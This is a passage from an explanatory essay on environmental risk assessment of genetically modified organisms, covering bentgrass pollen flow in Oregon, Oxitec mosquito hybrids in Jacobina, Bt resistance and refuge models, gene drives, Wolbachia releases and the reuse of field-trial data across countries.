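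In 2002, while the bentgrass was still under federal regulation, farmers planted 162 hectares of it for seed near Madras, in dry central Oregon, far from the state's main grass-seed farms. The state had set up a control area of 4,500 hectares there. *OAR 603-052-1240*, an Oregon administrative rule, requires at least a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) between bentgrass fields inside the area and conventional bentgrass outside it. Growers must also clear related grasses from field borders, roadsides and ditch banks within 165 feet (about 50 metres). Officials had therefore foreseen that pollen and seed would move, and they had to judge how far.

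Scientists at the EPA then collected seed from 138 sentinel bentgrass plants and 69 wild-growing relatives, raised the seedlings in a greenhouse and sprayed them with glyphosate (Watrud, Lee and colleagues, 2004, *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*). Seedlings from 75 of the sentinels and 29 of the wild-growing plants survived, and genetic tests confirmed that they carried the new gene. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that the pollen had travelled up to 21 kilometres, much further than anyone had previously measured. This distance is more than fifty times the quarter-mile separation.

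The distance makes sense in hindsight. About 1% of bentgrass pollen is still alive two hours after the plant sheds it, which amounts to a great many grains from 162 hectares. In a breeze of 10 kilometres an hour, a grain that stays aloft for those two hours travels 20 kilometres.

Small trials would have missed pollination at great distances. One early field study of modified bentgrass used 286 plants. If pollen from a plot that size fertilised one distant plant every hundred years, nobody would see it. Under the same conditions, a planting with 100,000 times as many plants would produce about a thousand of these crosses every year. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization*, make the general point that greenhouses and small plots cannot capture the extent of gene movement across a landscape. Even accurate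 measurements in a small plot therefore don't show how far genes will spread from a large field.

In 2003 strong winds also blew cut seed heads off the fields. The growers destroyed the crop after that summer's harvest and Scotts began removing the escaped plants, but some took root and shed pollen of their own. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith surveyed 610 kilometres of canals, ditches, roadsides and pipelines from 2003 to 2006 and tested about 372,000 seedlings grown from the seed of ordinary plants. They found 146 that had acquired the gene through pollen, including some in every year up to 2006, three years after the last harvest. The share of seedlings from ordinary creeping bentgrass that carried the gene fell from 2.7% in 2003 to none in 2006, but a few seedlings of related grasses still carried it that year. The researchers did not sample the same area each year, so the fall is only a rough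 guide to the trend. They also confirmed hybrids with redtop, a wild relative, and one with rabbitfoot grass, which belongs to a different genus.

Both Scotts and its regulator, APHIS, faced consequences. A 2005 USDA audit found that APHIS had not kept track of where field trials were or reviewed companies' plans for containing them, according to High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon*. In February 2007, a federal court held that APHIS had broken environmental law when it permitted field tests of modified grasses, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *International Ctr. for Tech. Assessment v. Johanns* (2007). APHIS fined Scotts $500,000 that year, the most it could.

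The inference that exposure would be small was wrong by a wide margin, but it is harder to say whether the gene did any harm. Watrud and colleagues left open whether it would persist in wild populations or change the plant communities around them. An APHIS official who had previously worked for Scotts saw no cause for concern, because bentgrass has never been a weed in corn, soya or wheat. The federal agencies that manage public land disagreed, because they already struggled to control bentgrass in natural areas and Roundup was one of their best tools for doing so. The gene gives bentgrass an advantage only where Roundup is sprayed, which includes that land.

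### Mosquitoes whose offspring should die

The British company Oxitec engineered a strain of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue and Zika, to carry a gene that kills its young. The company rears the insects with the antibiotic tetracycline, which switches the gene off, and releases the males. They mate with wild females, and the offspring die as larvae without the antibiotic. In principle, the strain reduces the wild population and then disappears from it.

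Brazil's biosafety commission approved the strain, OX513A, for release throughout the country in April 2014. It had laboratory results and data from trial releases in Brazil, Malaysia and the Cayman Islands. *Use of transgenic Aedes aegypti in Brazil* (de Andrade, Aragão and colleagues, 2016), which defends the decision, describes how the commission listed every hazard that specialists or the public had raised and then discarded those with no plausible route to harm. The list included gene flow and the survival of some offspring in which the lethal gene failed. The commission kept only the possibility that tetracycline in the environment might keep the larvae alive, and it judged even that unlikely because fresh water usually contains less than a hundredth of the concentration needed.

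Meanwhile the company was releasing the strain in Jacobina, a city of about 75,000 people in the state of Bahia. The city is surrounded by dry scrub where the mosquito can't breed, so its mosquitoes are nearly isolated. *Transgenic Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes Transfer Genes into a Natural Population* (Evans, Kotsakiozi and colleagues, 2019) puts the releases at about 450,000 males a week for 27 months from June 2013. *Jacobina controversy*, an article in the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, gives a figure about three times as high.

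Evans and colleagues compared the DNA of the released strain with that of local mosquitoes at more than 21,000 points to estimate how much of each insect's ancestry came from the release. Before the releases, no local mosquito had an estimate above 2%. A year into the releases, 69 of the 135 larvae sampled in the three treated neighbourhoods had estimates above 2%. In the last samples, taken 27 to 30 months after the releases began, 15 of 69 larvae were above 2%. The highest estimate for any of these larvae was about 13%.

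These numbers are less surprising than the headlines made them seem. Biologists had known since 2007 that 3 to 4% of the strain's offspring with wild mosquitoes reach adulthood in the laboratory. If half of Jacobina's females mated with released males, and 3% of those offspring survived while the other females bred normally, about 3% of the next generation of adults would be hybrids. A hybrid that breeds with a wild mosquito passes the lethal gene to only half its young. The rest can live normally, and get about a quarter of their ancestry from the released strain. This could happen in the field only if the surviving hybrids were fertile, and nobody knew whether they were.

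The commission had access to this reasoning. De Andrade and colleagues point out that only half the young of a surviving female would inherit the lethal gene, and that those would die. They offer this as reassurance, and it is reassuring about the lethal gene, but the half that live carry the rest of the released strain's genome, which came from Cuban and Mexican mosquitoes, into the local population.

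The ten co-authors soon disagreed about what the result meant. Jeffrey Powell of Yale, who led the study, told *Science* that something unanticipated had happened. Margareth Capurro of the University of São Paulo, also a co-author, said the hybrids were predictable and harmless. Six of the Brazilian authors asked the journal that had published the paper to retract it. According to *Pesquisa FAPESP*, neither Powell's suggestion that hybrids might resist insecticides better nor Capurro's that they might resist them worse had been tested in the field.

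In March 2020 Scientific Reports published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2020) about the paper. Six of the paper's authors agreed with it and four did not. The editors objected that readers could not tell from the title that the mosquitoes in question all lacked the inserted genes. They found no data behind the claim that mixed ancestry had "very likely" made the population more robust. They noted that the team had taken no samples more than a few weeks after the releases stopped, so the paper could not show whether the foreign ancestry persisted. The paper had also left out earlier work, by some of the same authors, which found that the inserted gene itself disappeared over time. The editors did not dispute that hybrids had bred.

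Oxitec replied in 2019 that it had long disclosed a survival rate of 3 to 5% in its regulatory filings, that the lethal gene died out soon after releases ended, and that the other genes from the strain also declined. This defence is reasonable, but in making it Oxitec conceded the main finding. Oxitec later claimed, in a statement on the editors' notice, that its technology "does not give rise to hybrid populations", which is hard to reconcile with its 2019 reply.

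The evidence so far supports the inference about the lethal gene. The broader expectation that the released strain would leave no genetic trace was wrong, at least while releases continued. Nobody has shown that the trace did any harm. In the laboratory, Evans and colleagues infected the two parent populations, the released strain and the original Jacobina mosquitoes, with one strain each of dengue and Zika virus. They found no significant difference between the two populations, but they did not test the hybrids.

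Collectors trapped the first larvae with mixed ancestry around December 2013, four months before the commission's approval, and the analysis of those larvae appeared in 2019. A regulator could have used the trial already under way to find out whether hybrids could breed.

### How often does the inference fail?

Monarchs, StarLink, bentgrass and Jacobina are well known because something went wrong or seemed to. Releases where nothing happened get little coverage, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the famous cases. Murphy and Krimsky describe two public controversies over the 13 registrations, and in the monarch case the field studies supported the EPA. By that count, its record looks good.

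Until 1999, companies submitted field studies of non-target insects voluntarily, so a moderate decline in a less familiar insect, such as a beetle, would probably have gone unnoticed. Harm to the monarch was more likely to be noticed because the butterfly is large, orange and popular, and a laboratory at Cornell was watching for threats to it.

The cases differ in the kind of barrier regulators relied on, which may help with the next case. The potato inference relied on a biological barrier, which is the same at any scale of planting. StarLink relied on thousands of strangers taking care, and bentgrass relied on distance, which protects less as the planted area grows. In Jacobina the barrier was biological but was known to fail 3 or 4% of the time, and the company was releasing hundreds of thousands of insects a week.

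The EPA changed its requirements in response. After 1999 it asked for field studies of non-target insect populations before registering a new Bt crop, and looked more closely at where endangered species live near the fields. After 2001 it also asked for field studies in different soils, climates and farming systems of how long the toxin lasts and how it affects soil life.

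## What if the only full test is the release itself?

The field studies that the EPA began to require after 1999 can show what a Bt crop does to the insects in a field, but not whether pests will evolve resistance to the toxin once farmers plant the crop on millions of hectares. Resistance depends on gene variants so rare that a trial plot might not contain one, and on which insects mate with each other across a whole region. Gene drives, which spread themselves through a wild population, are even harder to test, because an outdoor trial may start the spread it is meant to study. In both cases regulators have to base their decisions on modelling and find out after the release whether it was right.

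Resistance to Bt also harms people other than the farmers who cause it. Organic growers would lose a spray they rely on, and other farmers might return to more toxic chemicals. Murphy and Krimsky point out that the EPA had never tried to prevent resistance to a conventional pesticide. But from 1995 it required the makers of Bt corn and cotton to have a plan for delaying resistance to Bt.

### How a refuge delays resistance

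The plan depends on a refuge, an area of ordinary crop near the Bt crop where susceptible insects can survive. It assumes that resistance comes from a rare version of a single gene. Each insect inherits one copy of the gene from each parent, and resistance is recessive if an insect needs two resistant copies to survive on the Bt crop. An insect with one resistant copy is a carrier.

*Subpanel on Bacillus thuringiensis (Bt) Plant-Pesticides and Resistance Management* (1998), from the EPA's outside advisers on the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel, defined a high dose as 25 times the toxin concentration needed to kill susceptible larvae, a dose that should also kill nearly all carriers. It also recommended that the refuge supply 500 susceptible adults for every resistant adult from the Bt field.

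Suppose that one in 1,000 copies of the gene confers resistance. If insects mate at random, a million caterpillars would include about one with two resistant copies (0.001 × 0.001) and about 2,000 carriers with exactly one. Under ideal conditions, a high dose kills every caterpillar except the one with two resistant copies. If the refuge supplies 500 susceptible moths for every survivor, the survivor almost certainly mates with a susceptible moth. All their young are carriers, and those that hatch on the Bt crop die. Without a refuge, the survivor could mate only with another survivor.

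If half the carriers survive, about 1,000 leave the field alive. When they mate with refuge moths, half their young are carriers, and half of those survive on the Bt crop while nearly all their susceptible siblings die. Resistance now spreads even if no two fully resistant insects mate, and the refuge can only dilute it.

The panel put this reasoning into a simple model. If *q* is the share of gene copies that are resistant, its value in the next generation is

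*q*′ = *q* × [*q* × *w*₂ + (1 − *q*) × *w*₁] ÷ *w*

where *w*₂ and *w*₁ are the survival rates of insects with two resistant copies and with one, counting both the refuge and the Bt crop, and *w* is the average survival rate of the whole population. With a 4% refuge and a dose that only 0.2% of carriers survive, *w*₁ is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.002, or about 0.042. For susceptible insects, of which 0.1% survive on the crop, the figure is 0.041. Carriers therefore do only about 2% better than susceptible insects. If half of carriers survive on the crop, they do nearly 13 times better.

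The table shows how long resistance takes to spread from a starting frequency of 0.001. The panel reported the figures in the top two rows, 36 and 19. The other rows use the same equation with different assumptions.

| Refuge | Carriers surviving on the Bt crop | Generations until half of gene copies are resistant |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2% | 36 |
| 10% | 3.2% | 19 |
| None | 0.2% | 5 |
| 4% | 50% | 5 |
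| 50% | 50% | 19 |

For an insect with two generations a year, 36 generations is 18 years. If half the carriers survive, even a refuge on half the land gives only about half that time. If the starting frequency is 0.005 instead of 0.001, the panel's 18 years fall to about seven.

The target of 500 to one also depends on how common resistance is. The panel's main text gives the target for a resistance gene frequency of 0.05, but the ratios in its appendix are based on 0.005. At 0.05, one insect in 400 has two copies of the resistance gene, and farmers would have to leave more than half their land as refuge to reach 500 to one. The 0.05 is probably a slip, but the EPA repeated it in 2001.

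### Approval before anyone could check the model

The panel did not think its model was enough to set refuge sizes. Its members all agreed that models were useful for comparing refuge designs, but that many inputs were missing and nobody had tested the models' accuracy in the field. In its *Biopesticides Registration Action Document* (2001), the EPA accepted that only resistance in the field could validate the models. However, a later panel had told the agency that without models it would have little scientific reason to prefer one plan to another.

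The EPA approved Bt corn and cotton on the condition that the companies test the model's assumptions in the field. This was a sensible compromise because researchers can measure the toxin dose and track moths' movements without waiting for resistance to evolve.

The dose was the easiest assumption to check. The 1998 panel knew of only five methods, all imperfect, and accepted any two of them. By 2000 the EPA's advisers were satisfied that Bt corn gave the European corn borer a high dose, and that Bt cotton probably did the same for the tobacco budworm and the pink bollworm. They also concluded that no Bt cotton gave the cotton bollworm a high dose. The EPA therefore knew that a central assumption was false for at least one pest, and considered a larger refuge a possible remedy.

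Researchers estimated how common resistance already was by inbreeding the descendants of single wild females, so that some offspring would carry two copies of any hidden recessive resistance gene. They screened 1,200 such families of European corn borer from France and the United States and concluded with 95% confidence that the gene's frequency was below about 0.00125. The EPA took this and smaller studies as support for its assumption that the frequency was below 0.001, a slightly stronger claim than those results justified.

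Farmers' behaviour was harder to predict. In a 1995 survey, 83% of Iowa farmers said they would follow a resistance plan if seed companies or universities recommended one. Two years later, Bt corn was yielding 15 to 40 bushels an acre more than ordinary corn in the western corn belt, and the panel heard that some bankers had begun to require farmers to plant it.

The companies also had to monitor pests for resistance, but monitoring gives little warning. In the panel's 36-generation case, resistance takes about 28 generations to rise from 0.1% of gene copies to 1%, then only about seven more to pass half. The EPA's advisers said the standard test could at best detect resistance at about 1%. Even that is optimistic if resistance is recessive, because only one larva in 10,000 would then have the two copies needed to be resistant. The companies aimed to collect 100 to 200 larvae at each location,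 and a sample of 200 would have about a 2% chance of including a resistant one.

A test can also miss resistance because of what researchers feed the larvae. In north-eastern Spain, where Bt maize suffered unexpected damage in 2021, larvae of another corn borer later showed signs of reduced susceptibility but could not complete their development on Bt leaves. According to the *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, the leaves contain more toxin than the stalks, which larvae bore into soon after hatching. A larva that dies on a leaf in the laboratory might therefore have survived in the field.

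### What the pests did

The closest thing to a test of the refuge is a comparison of the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, in three countries (Tabashnik, 2025, *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*). In India farmers planted few refuges, and the pest became resistant to cotton with two Bt toxins in less than ten years. In China resistance rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common. In the United States farmers planted refuges for ten years, and the pest never became resistant.

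China provides the best evidence here, because the trend in resistance there reversed when the refuges changed. Comparisons between countries are weaker because much else differs. The American result is also hard to credit to refuges alone after 2006, when the authorities in Arizona began releasing sterile moths. They had released 11.4 billion by 2014, and the US government declared the pest eradicated in 2018.

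Some American populations of the cotton bollworm were resistant by 2002, as the theory predicts for a pest that never gets a high dose. Farmers there could plant as little as 4% of their cotton as refuge. Australia required a 70% refuge to slow resistance in two related species, then completely replaced its one-toxin cotton with two-toxin cotton. Both species were still susceptible to both toxins more than a decade later. American farmers grew both kinds of cotton side by side for eight years, which gave the bollworm a chance to overcome one toxin at a time, and it became resistant to both.

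Almost none of the assumptions held for the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots. The first Bt maize against it reached the market in 2003. In 2009 researchers collected beetles from Iowa fields where the crop had suffered severe root damage, and in 2011 they reported the first case of any beetle evolving resistance to a Bt toxin in the field. According to *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, the longer a field had grown the crop, the better its beetles survived on it. The rootworm has one generation a year, so resistance became a problem within six generations.

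*Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* gives several reasons for the resistance. The maize did not produce a high dose, so carriers survived. Most adults move only about 40 metres a day, and females often mate near the plant where they emerged, so beetles from a separate refuge block seldom reached the resistant ones. Resistance also did the beetles little harm on ordinary maize, so it did not fade there. All of this is consistent with the model, in which resistance takes about five generations when half the carriers survive and the refuge is small. The mistake was to rely on a refuge when the dose was too low and the beetles moved so little. Researchers could have measured the dose and the movement before 2003.

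The European corn borer shows the risk of declaring success too early. ISAAA's *Success of High-Dose/Refuge Resistance Management Strategy* (2011) listed it among four pests still susceptible after 15 years of Bt crops in the United States and Canada. In 2018 researchers found resistant corn borers in Nova Scotia, and later in Quebec and Manitoba. *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* reports resistance to two more toxins in Canadian plots between 2019 and 2023. The panel's model predicted only a delay in resistance, and the delay of more than twenty years is close to its best case.

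Researchers keep a worldwide count of cases, each the response of one pest species to one toxin in one country. They call resistance practical when more than half the insects in a population are resistant and the crop has become less effective in the field. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) found that practical resistance rose from three cases in 2005 to 26 in 2020, out of 73 examined. The pests had lost no susceptibility in 30 of the other cases, and in the remaining 17 they had lost some but the crop still worked. By August 2024, Tabashnik had counted 30 cases of practical resistance out of 80, involving 11 species in seven countries.

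This record is mixed, but better than some experts expected. Tabashnik recalls that modellers in 1997 thought resistance could appear in as little as three years. Resistance has also evolved more slowly where it was recessive and refuges were abundant, roughly as the theory predicts. Tabashnik's team lists several seed companies among its collaborators, but the count does not make their products look good.

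### Gene drives and small escapes

If a Bt crop failed, the EPA could at least cancel its registration, but no one can recall a gene drive or an open-weight AI model after release.

An insect with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to half its young. A gene drive built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the matching place on the insect's other chromosome, and the cell usually repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. The insect then has two copies and passes the drive to nearly all its young. Sometimes the cell rejoins the cut ends instead, which usually leaves a mutation that prevents the drive from cutting there again.

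Let *P* be the chance that the cell copies the drive, and *f* the reproductive success of an insect with one copy, compared with a wild one. On average, the insect passes the drive to (1 + *P*)/2 of its young rather than half, so a rare drive spreads if

*f* × (1 + *P*) > 1

Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, took *P* from published experiments, where it ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. At 0.37, a drive spreads even if insects carrying it have 25% fewer offspring, and at 0.99, it spreads even if they have nearly 50% fewer. Experimenters had seldom measured *f*, but with margins this wide, the drive would fail only if they were badly wrong about it.

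The formula applies to very large populations, and a few escaped insects might die before they breed. Noble and colleagues therefore simulated small releases, with *P* at 0.5 and a 10% reduction in fitness. In a population of 500, releasing ten insects almost guaranteed that the drive would spread. They then linked five populations of 100 and released 15 insects into one of them. Even with only one migrant every two generations, the drive was virtually certain to escape to another population.

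In these simulations, mutations that the drive couldn't cut kept it from reaching every insect, but only after it had spread widely. Other researchers had suggested that such mutations would stop a drive and so serve as a safeguard. More than half the population had to be resistant beforehand to keep the drive's average peak below 10%.

The US National Academies had tentatively endorsed contained field trials of gene drives. If Noble and colleagues are right, a trial of this kind of drive is contained only if almost no insect can leave. The usual approach of starting small and expanding doesn't work, because the size of the release makes little difference to how far the drive spreads.

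Noble and colleagues' model leaves out local ecology and the possibility that laboratory insects mate poorly with wild ones. It also covers only drives that alter a population, while the leading malaria projects aim to suppress one. A suppression drive may wipe out the local insects, and itself with them, before any of them migrate. Noble's team still urged caution until someone had modelled the spread of suppression drives explicitly.

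A gene drive that spreads only above a certain frequency might make a real trial possible, because a few escapees would not start an invasion. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) modelled such drives in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*. Researchers have also proposed releasing a second drive to undo a harmful one, but *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that the second drive would leave its own CRISPR machinery in the population.

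### Malaria mosquitoes, from cage to field

Target Malaria, a research consortium coordinated from Imperial College London, is developing gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. NewsGhana's *Inside the science* describes the consortium's stages of testing. Researchers first check how mosquitoes inherit the modification in small cages. In larger indoor cages that imitate natural conditions, they then compare the insects' lifespan, biting and insecticide resistance with those of wild mosquitoes. Alongside this work they run mathematical models, which are the only source of predictions about wild populations.

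The cage results are strong. One drive, which makes females sterile, controlled populations in large cages over the course of a year. In December 2025 the programme reported that another, which also produces mostly males, eliminated caged populations without generating resistance, according to NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*. But a mutation too rare to appear in a cage could still appear in a wild population millions of times larger. Cages also have no migration, so they can't test the part of the prediction that worries Noble and colleagues most.

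Target Malaria planned to start by releasing modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, the mechanism that would spread the modification through the population. Researchers can use them to study how the insects survive and disperse outdoors. Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved such a release in July 2025, and it took place on 11 August. Later that month the government halted the project, sealed the laboratories and ordered the destruction of the remaining samples, as Pulse Ghana's *Here’s why Capt. Traoré banned Bill Gates-backed ‘modified mosquito’ project* reports. It later terminated the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. More data might have answered the objections about risk and impact, but not the one about sovereignty.

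Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030, and Ugandan researchers are studying a contained line of modified mosquitoes that has no gene drive. In May 2026 the World Health Organization and two other bodies brought about 50 experts from 15 African countries to Accra to discuss regulation. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to settle who would be liable for harm and whether they could stop a release once it had begun. Judging by the models, they probably could not if the drive needs only a few insects to spread.

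### When experts supply the probabilities

Australia had already approved the release of an organism meant to spread by itself. *Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives inside insect cells, and females pass it on through their eggs. It also alters insects' reproduction in ways that help it spread. Researchers put it into *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, where it makes it harder for the dengue virus to multiply, and proposed to release the mosquitoes in north Queensland in the 2010–11 wet season.

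*Risk Associated with the Release of Wolbachia-Infected Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes* (Murray, Jansen and De Barro, 2016) describes how Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, assessed the risks of such a release. Nobody had done one before, so there were few data. CSIRO asked experts and local residents what could go wrong and collected 109 hazards. It grouped these into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which arrows run from causes to effects. Experts estimated the probability of each event under every combination of its causes, and software combined the estimates.

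The network gave a 12.5% probability that over 30 years the mosquitoes would cause more harm than the wild ones already did. The experts then agreed on a round figure of 0.10 for the likelihood and scored the consequences at 0.10 on a scale from zero to one. Multiplying the two gave 0.01, which counted as negligible. The verdict therefore depends as much on the experts' view that any harm would be mild as on the network.

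Experts supplied every number in the network. Laboratory findings affected those numbers only when they changed an expert's mind, as they did on whether *Wolbachia* might infect other species. Murray and colleagues accept that measured rates, where they exist, would be better than opinions. CSIRO did the work under contract to the University of Queensland, but an independent panel oversaw the methods.

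A network of opinions is much harder to check than the refuge model. When the rootworm became resistant, researchers could trace the failure to the dose and the beetles' habits. If no extra harm occurs in Queensland over the 30 years, that would fit an estimate of 2% or 30% almost as well as 12.5%. The same analysis gave a 46% probability that the release would miss its target date. The project met the date, but that is equally weak evidence of whether the estimate was good.

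The exercise was more useful for finding hazards than for measuring them. The most serious hazard it found was that residents would think dengue had gone and stop clearing the standing water where mosquitoes breed. No laboratory test of the bacterium would have revealed that, and the project could respond by talking to residents. The mosquitoes have since established themselves around the release sites. *Risk Assessment on the Release of Wolbachia-Infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* describes how Indonesian experts later used the same kind of network before a release in Yogyakarta and again judged the risk negligible.

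## When does likeness to a known organism replace new tests?

Most new organisms are far less novel than a mosquito carrying *Wolbachia*. A modified soybean, for example, differs in only one or a few genes from a crop that farmers have grown for thousands of years. If the new plant matches the old one in every respect that affects the risk, a regulator can use the old plant's record in place of new data. European rules for AI make a similar allowance for models that are similar to ones already assessed.

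The old plant's record is empirical evidence, but the claim that the new plant matches it in the ways that matter is partly theoretical, because someone has to decide which traits matter before measuring them. The argument fails if nobody looked for harm from the old plant, if the comparison misses an important difference, or if people use the new plant in a way they never used the old one.

Regulators have several names for this kind of reasoning. *Update of Argentina's Regulatory Policies on the Environmental Risk Assessment* (Vesprini, Whelan and colleagues, 2022) gives official definitions of two of them. Familiarity means existing scientific knowledge, experimental evidence and regulatory experience of a crop or of the protein that an added gene makes. History of safe use means a tradition of use without harm, which Argentina accepts as strong evidence even where formal studies are few.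 A developer can no longer rely on either kind of evidence if new information undermines the earlier conclusions. Substantial equivalence means judging food from a modified plant by comparing it with food from a conventional plant that people have long eaten safely. Data transportability means using test results from one place in another because the two places are alike.

A new organism can also resemble one with a bad record. The modified bentgrass in Oregon had the same tiny seeds, windblown pollen and wild relatives as ordinary bentgrass, which was a good reason to expect it to spread.

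### Carrying a field trial across a border

In a confined field trial, researchers grow a modified crop beside a nearly identical one without the modification and compare them. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues propose four conditions for using the results in another country:

1. The trial and its report meet the second country's minimum requirements.
2. The climate and farming methods at the trial site are relevant to the places where farmers will grow the crop.
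3. The regulator receives an evidence-based justification for accepting the foreign data.
4. The regulator has a scientific way to decide whether those data are enough or more trials are necessary.

Their framework covers the first three conditions and leaves the fourth, which is probably the hardest, for further work.

They suggest checking the second condition by comparing climate zones. One scheme divides the world into 115 zones by temperature, dryness and seasonal variation. Thirty of them account for 80% of the world's rain-fed maize, and five account for 80% of American production. National borders are a poor guide to these zones. In one analysis of maize trials, some sites in Argentina resembled sites in Brazil more than they resembled other Argentine sites. The EPA already uses similar reasoning for pesticides, accepting studies on foreign soil that has the same characteristics as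 American soil from a similar area of use.

The framework gives less weight to pests, weeds and diseases because researchers control them in the same way in both plots. This is reasonable for testing whether the modification changed the crop in unintended ways, but less reasonable for testing how the crop affects its surroundings, since two fields with the same weather can have different butterflies and wild relatives of the crop nearby. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues accept that local trials will probably be necessary for some crops, such as one that can grow outside its usual range.

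Nakai and colleagues no longer require a similar climate. They would accept well-designed trials from many varied sites, and have a regulator ask for a local trial only if someone can identify a plausible way the crop could cause harm under local conditions. They reason that if the modified and ordinary plants behave alike in many climates, they will probably behave alike in a new one. Argentina has moved in the same direction. It first required local trials, then accepted foreign ones from similar environments, and now accepts conclusions from a wide range of environments unless there is a specific local concern. The Argentine paper's lead author worked for the agriculture ministry when he wrote it and for Bayer by 2024.

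This approach fails if no one thinks of the harm first, and in 1995 the EPA did not think of corn pollen landing on milkweed. But a routine local trial would not have revealed that danger either, because researchers in these trials mostly measure the crop itself.

Few regulators have gone as far as Argentina. Canada has sometimes accepted foreign data alone as evidence of a crop's composition. African countries generally require their own trials, which according to Nakai and colleagues take about three years in each country, compared with one year in most other regions.

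### Japan's trials of familiar crops

Japan grows no modified crops commercially, but it imports a lot of modified grain, some of which could spill in transit and sprout. Its regulators therefore required a local field trial of each new modified crop. In 2014 they waived this requirement for maize if scientists clearly understood how the protein made by the added gene worked and the gene's effect was comparable to that of traits Japan had already approved. They extended the waiver to cotton in 2019, and by 2024 they had accepted seven types of maize without local trials.

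In *Consideration of familiarity accumulated in the confined field trials*, Matsushita, Goto and colleagues (2020) argue for extending it to soybeans. Most of the authors worked for seed companies. Sixteen modified soybeans had gone through Japanese assessment since 2004, and the companies released trial data on 11 of them. The developers found no difference they considered harmful in any of the 11 trials. The table shows some of the larger differences and one small one.

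| Soybean | Measurement | Modified | Ordinary | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS-68416-4 | Seedlings established | 99.0% | 80.2% | +23% | Yes |
| MON-87705-6 | Branches per plant | 7.0 | 6.1 | +15% | Yes |
| MON-87751-7 | Stem length | 104.2 cm | 108.7 cm | −4% | Yes |
| DAS-81419-2 | Stem length | 52.0 cm | 62.9 cm | −17% | No |
| DP-356043-5 | Pods per plant | 43.9 | 57.1 | −23% | No |

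A 4% difference in stem length was significant in one trial, but a 17% difference was not significant in another, so at least some of these trials could have missed quite large differences.

Matsushita and colleagues give reasons for dismissing the significant differences. When the developer of the first soybean repeated the seedling test in a glasshouse, the figures were 98.3% and 95.0%, which did not differ significantly. The second soybean had more branches but not significantly more pods, so there was no sign that it would produce more seed. These explanations are plausible, but a trial will rarely stop a crop if developers can explain away any difference after seeing it.

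The authors also report strong correlations between modified and ordinary plants across the 11 trials. This is weak evidence of likeness, because the correlation would be perfect even if every modified plant were exactly a fifth taller than its ordinary counterpart. The measurements clustered around the line where the two are equal, which is more informative.

Even if every trial had been sensitive enough, 11 trials without a problem would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 24% of modified soybeans behaving differently in Japan, since 0.76¹¹ is about 0.05. Matsushita and colleagues can also draw on a larger record. Japan had given about 160 environmental approvals for modified crops, and its local trials had never led to a different conclusion from the foreign ones.

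Their stronger argument is that soybean is an annual whose seeds do not last long, and that every plant in the overwintering tests died, modified or not. Japan would also lose little by dropping these trials, since each one covered a single site in a single year. But Japan, unlike the United States, has a wild soybean that can cross with the crop, so American trials cannot show what an added gene would do in that wild plant. The Japanese trials did not show this either, because they measured crossing only between modified and ordinary crop plants, and such crossing occurred in at most 0.23% of seeds.

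### What a comparison can miss

European assessors require a more thorough comparison of modified crops with conventional ones. According to *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops*, a company must grow the modified crop at eight or more sites, with four plots at each, beside its conventional counterpart and at least three other ordinary varieties. The company then compares the nutrients and other components of all these plants. The extra varieties show how much each component varies among crops that people already eat.

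Critics object to how EFSA uses this range. *Complexity Meets Risk* reports that whenever a modified plant has differed from its counterpart, EFSA has accepted the company's argument that the difference was within natural variation and did not affect safety. The listed components are those that matter for food and animal feed, such as nutrients, natural toxins and allergens. The critics accept that comparison is useful for assessing food if the assessors have a safe reference plant and measure relevant components, but they see more problems with using it to assess environmental risk.

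Suppose that ordinary varieties of a crop contain between 2 and 10 units of a natural toxin. The parent plant contains 3 and the modified one contains 9. People already eat varieties with 10, which is a fair reason to accept the toxin level in the modified plant. But the toxin has tripled, which suggests that the modification disturbed the plant's chemistry and may have changed other substances that nobody measured. The toxin range gives no information about those substances.

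Defenders reply that developers discard plants with odd characteristics long before they apply for approval. Vesprini and colleagues cite a review which found that after 20 years of assessments, regulators had judged every commercial modified crop equivalent to conventional varieties, except those whose composition was deliberately altered. *Challenges and opportunities* argues that Europe asks for too much. When a breeder crosses two modified plants that EFSA has already assessed, the agency requires a new composition study, but most countries do not.

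The two sides disagree about why these comparisons almost never find anything that assessors consider harmful. Harmful changes may be very rare, or the comparisons may be unable to detect them. Researchers could test the second explanation by running the same comparison on a plant they know has a hidden alteration and seeing whether the assessors notice it.

The method also needs a suitable plant for comparison, and there might be none if a developer has deliberately made a large change to a plant's composition. *Safety assessment of genetically modified plants with deliberately altered composition* explains that EFSA's guidance requires a full assessment of the modified plant itself when there is no such plant to compare it with.

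Even a good match with a conventional crop shows only that the new crop poses no greater environmental risk than the old one. The National Research Council's committee found that some conventional crops can themselves pose environmental hazards.

### A Bt toxin without a record

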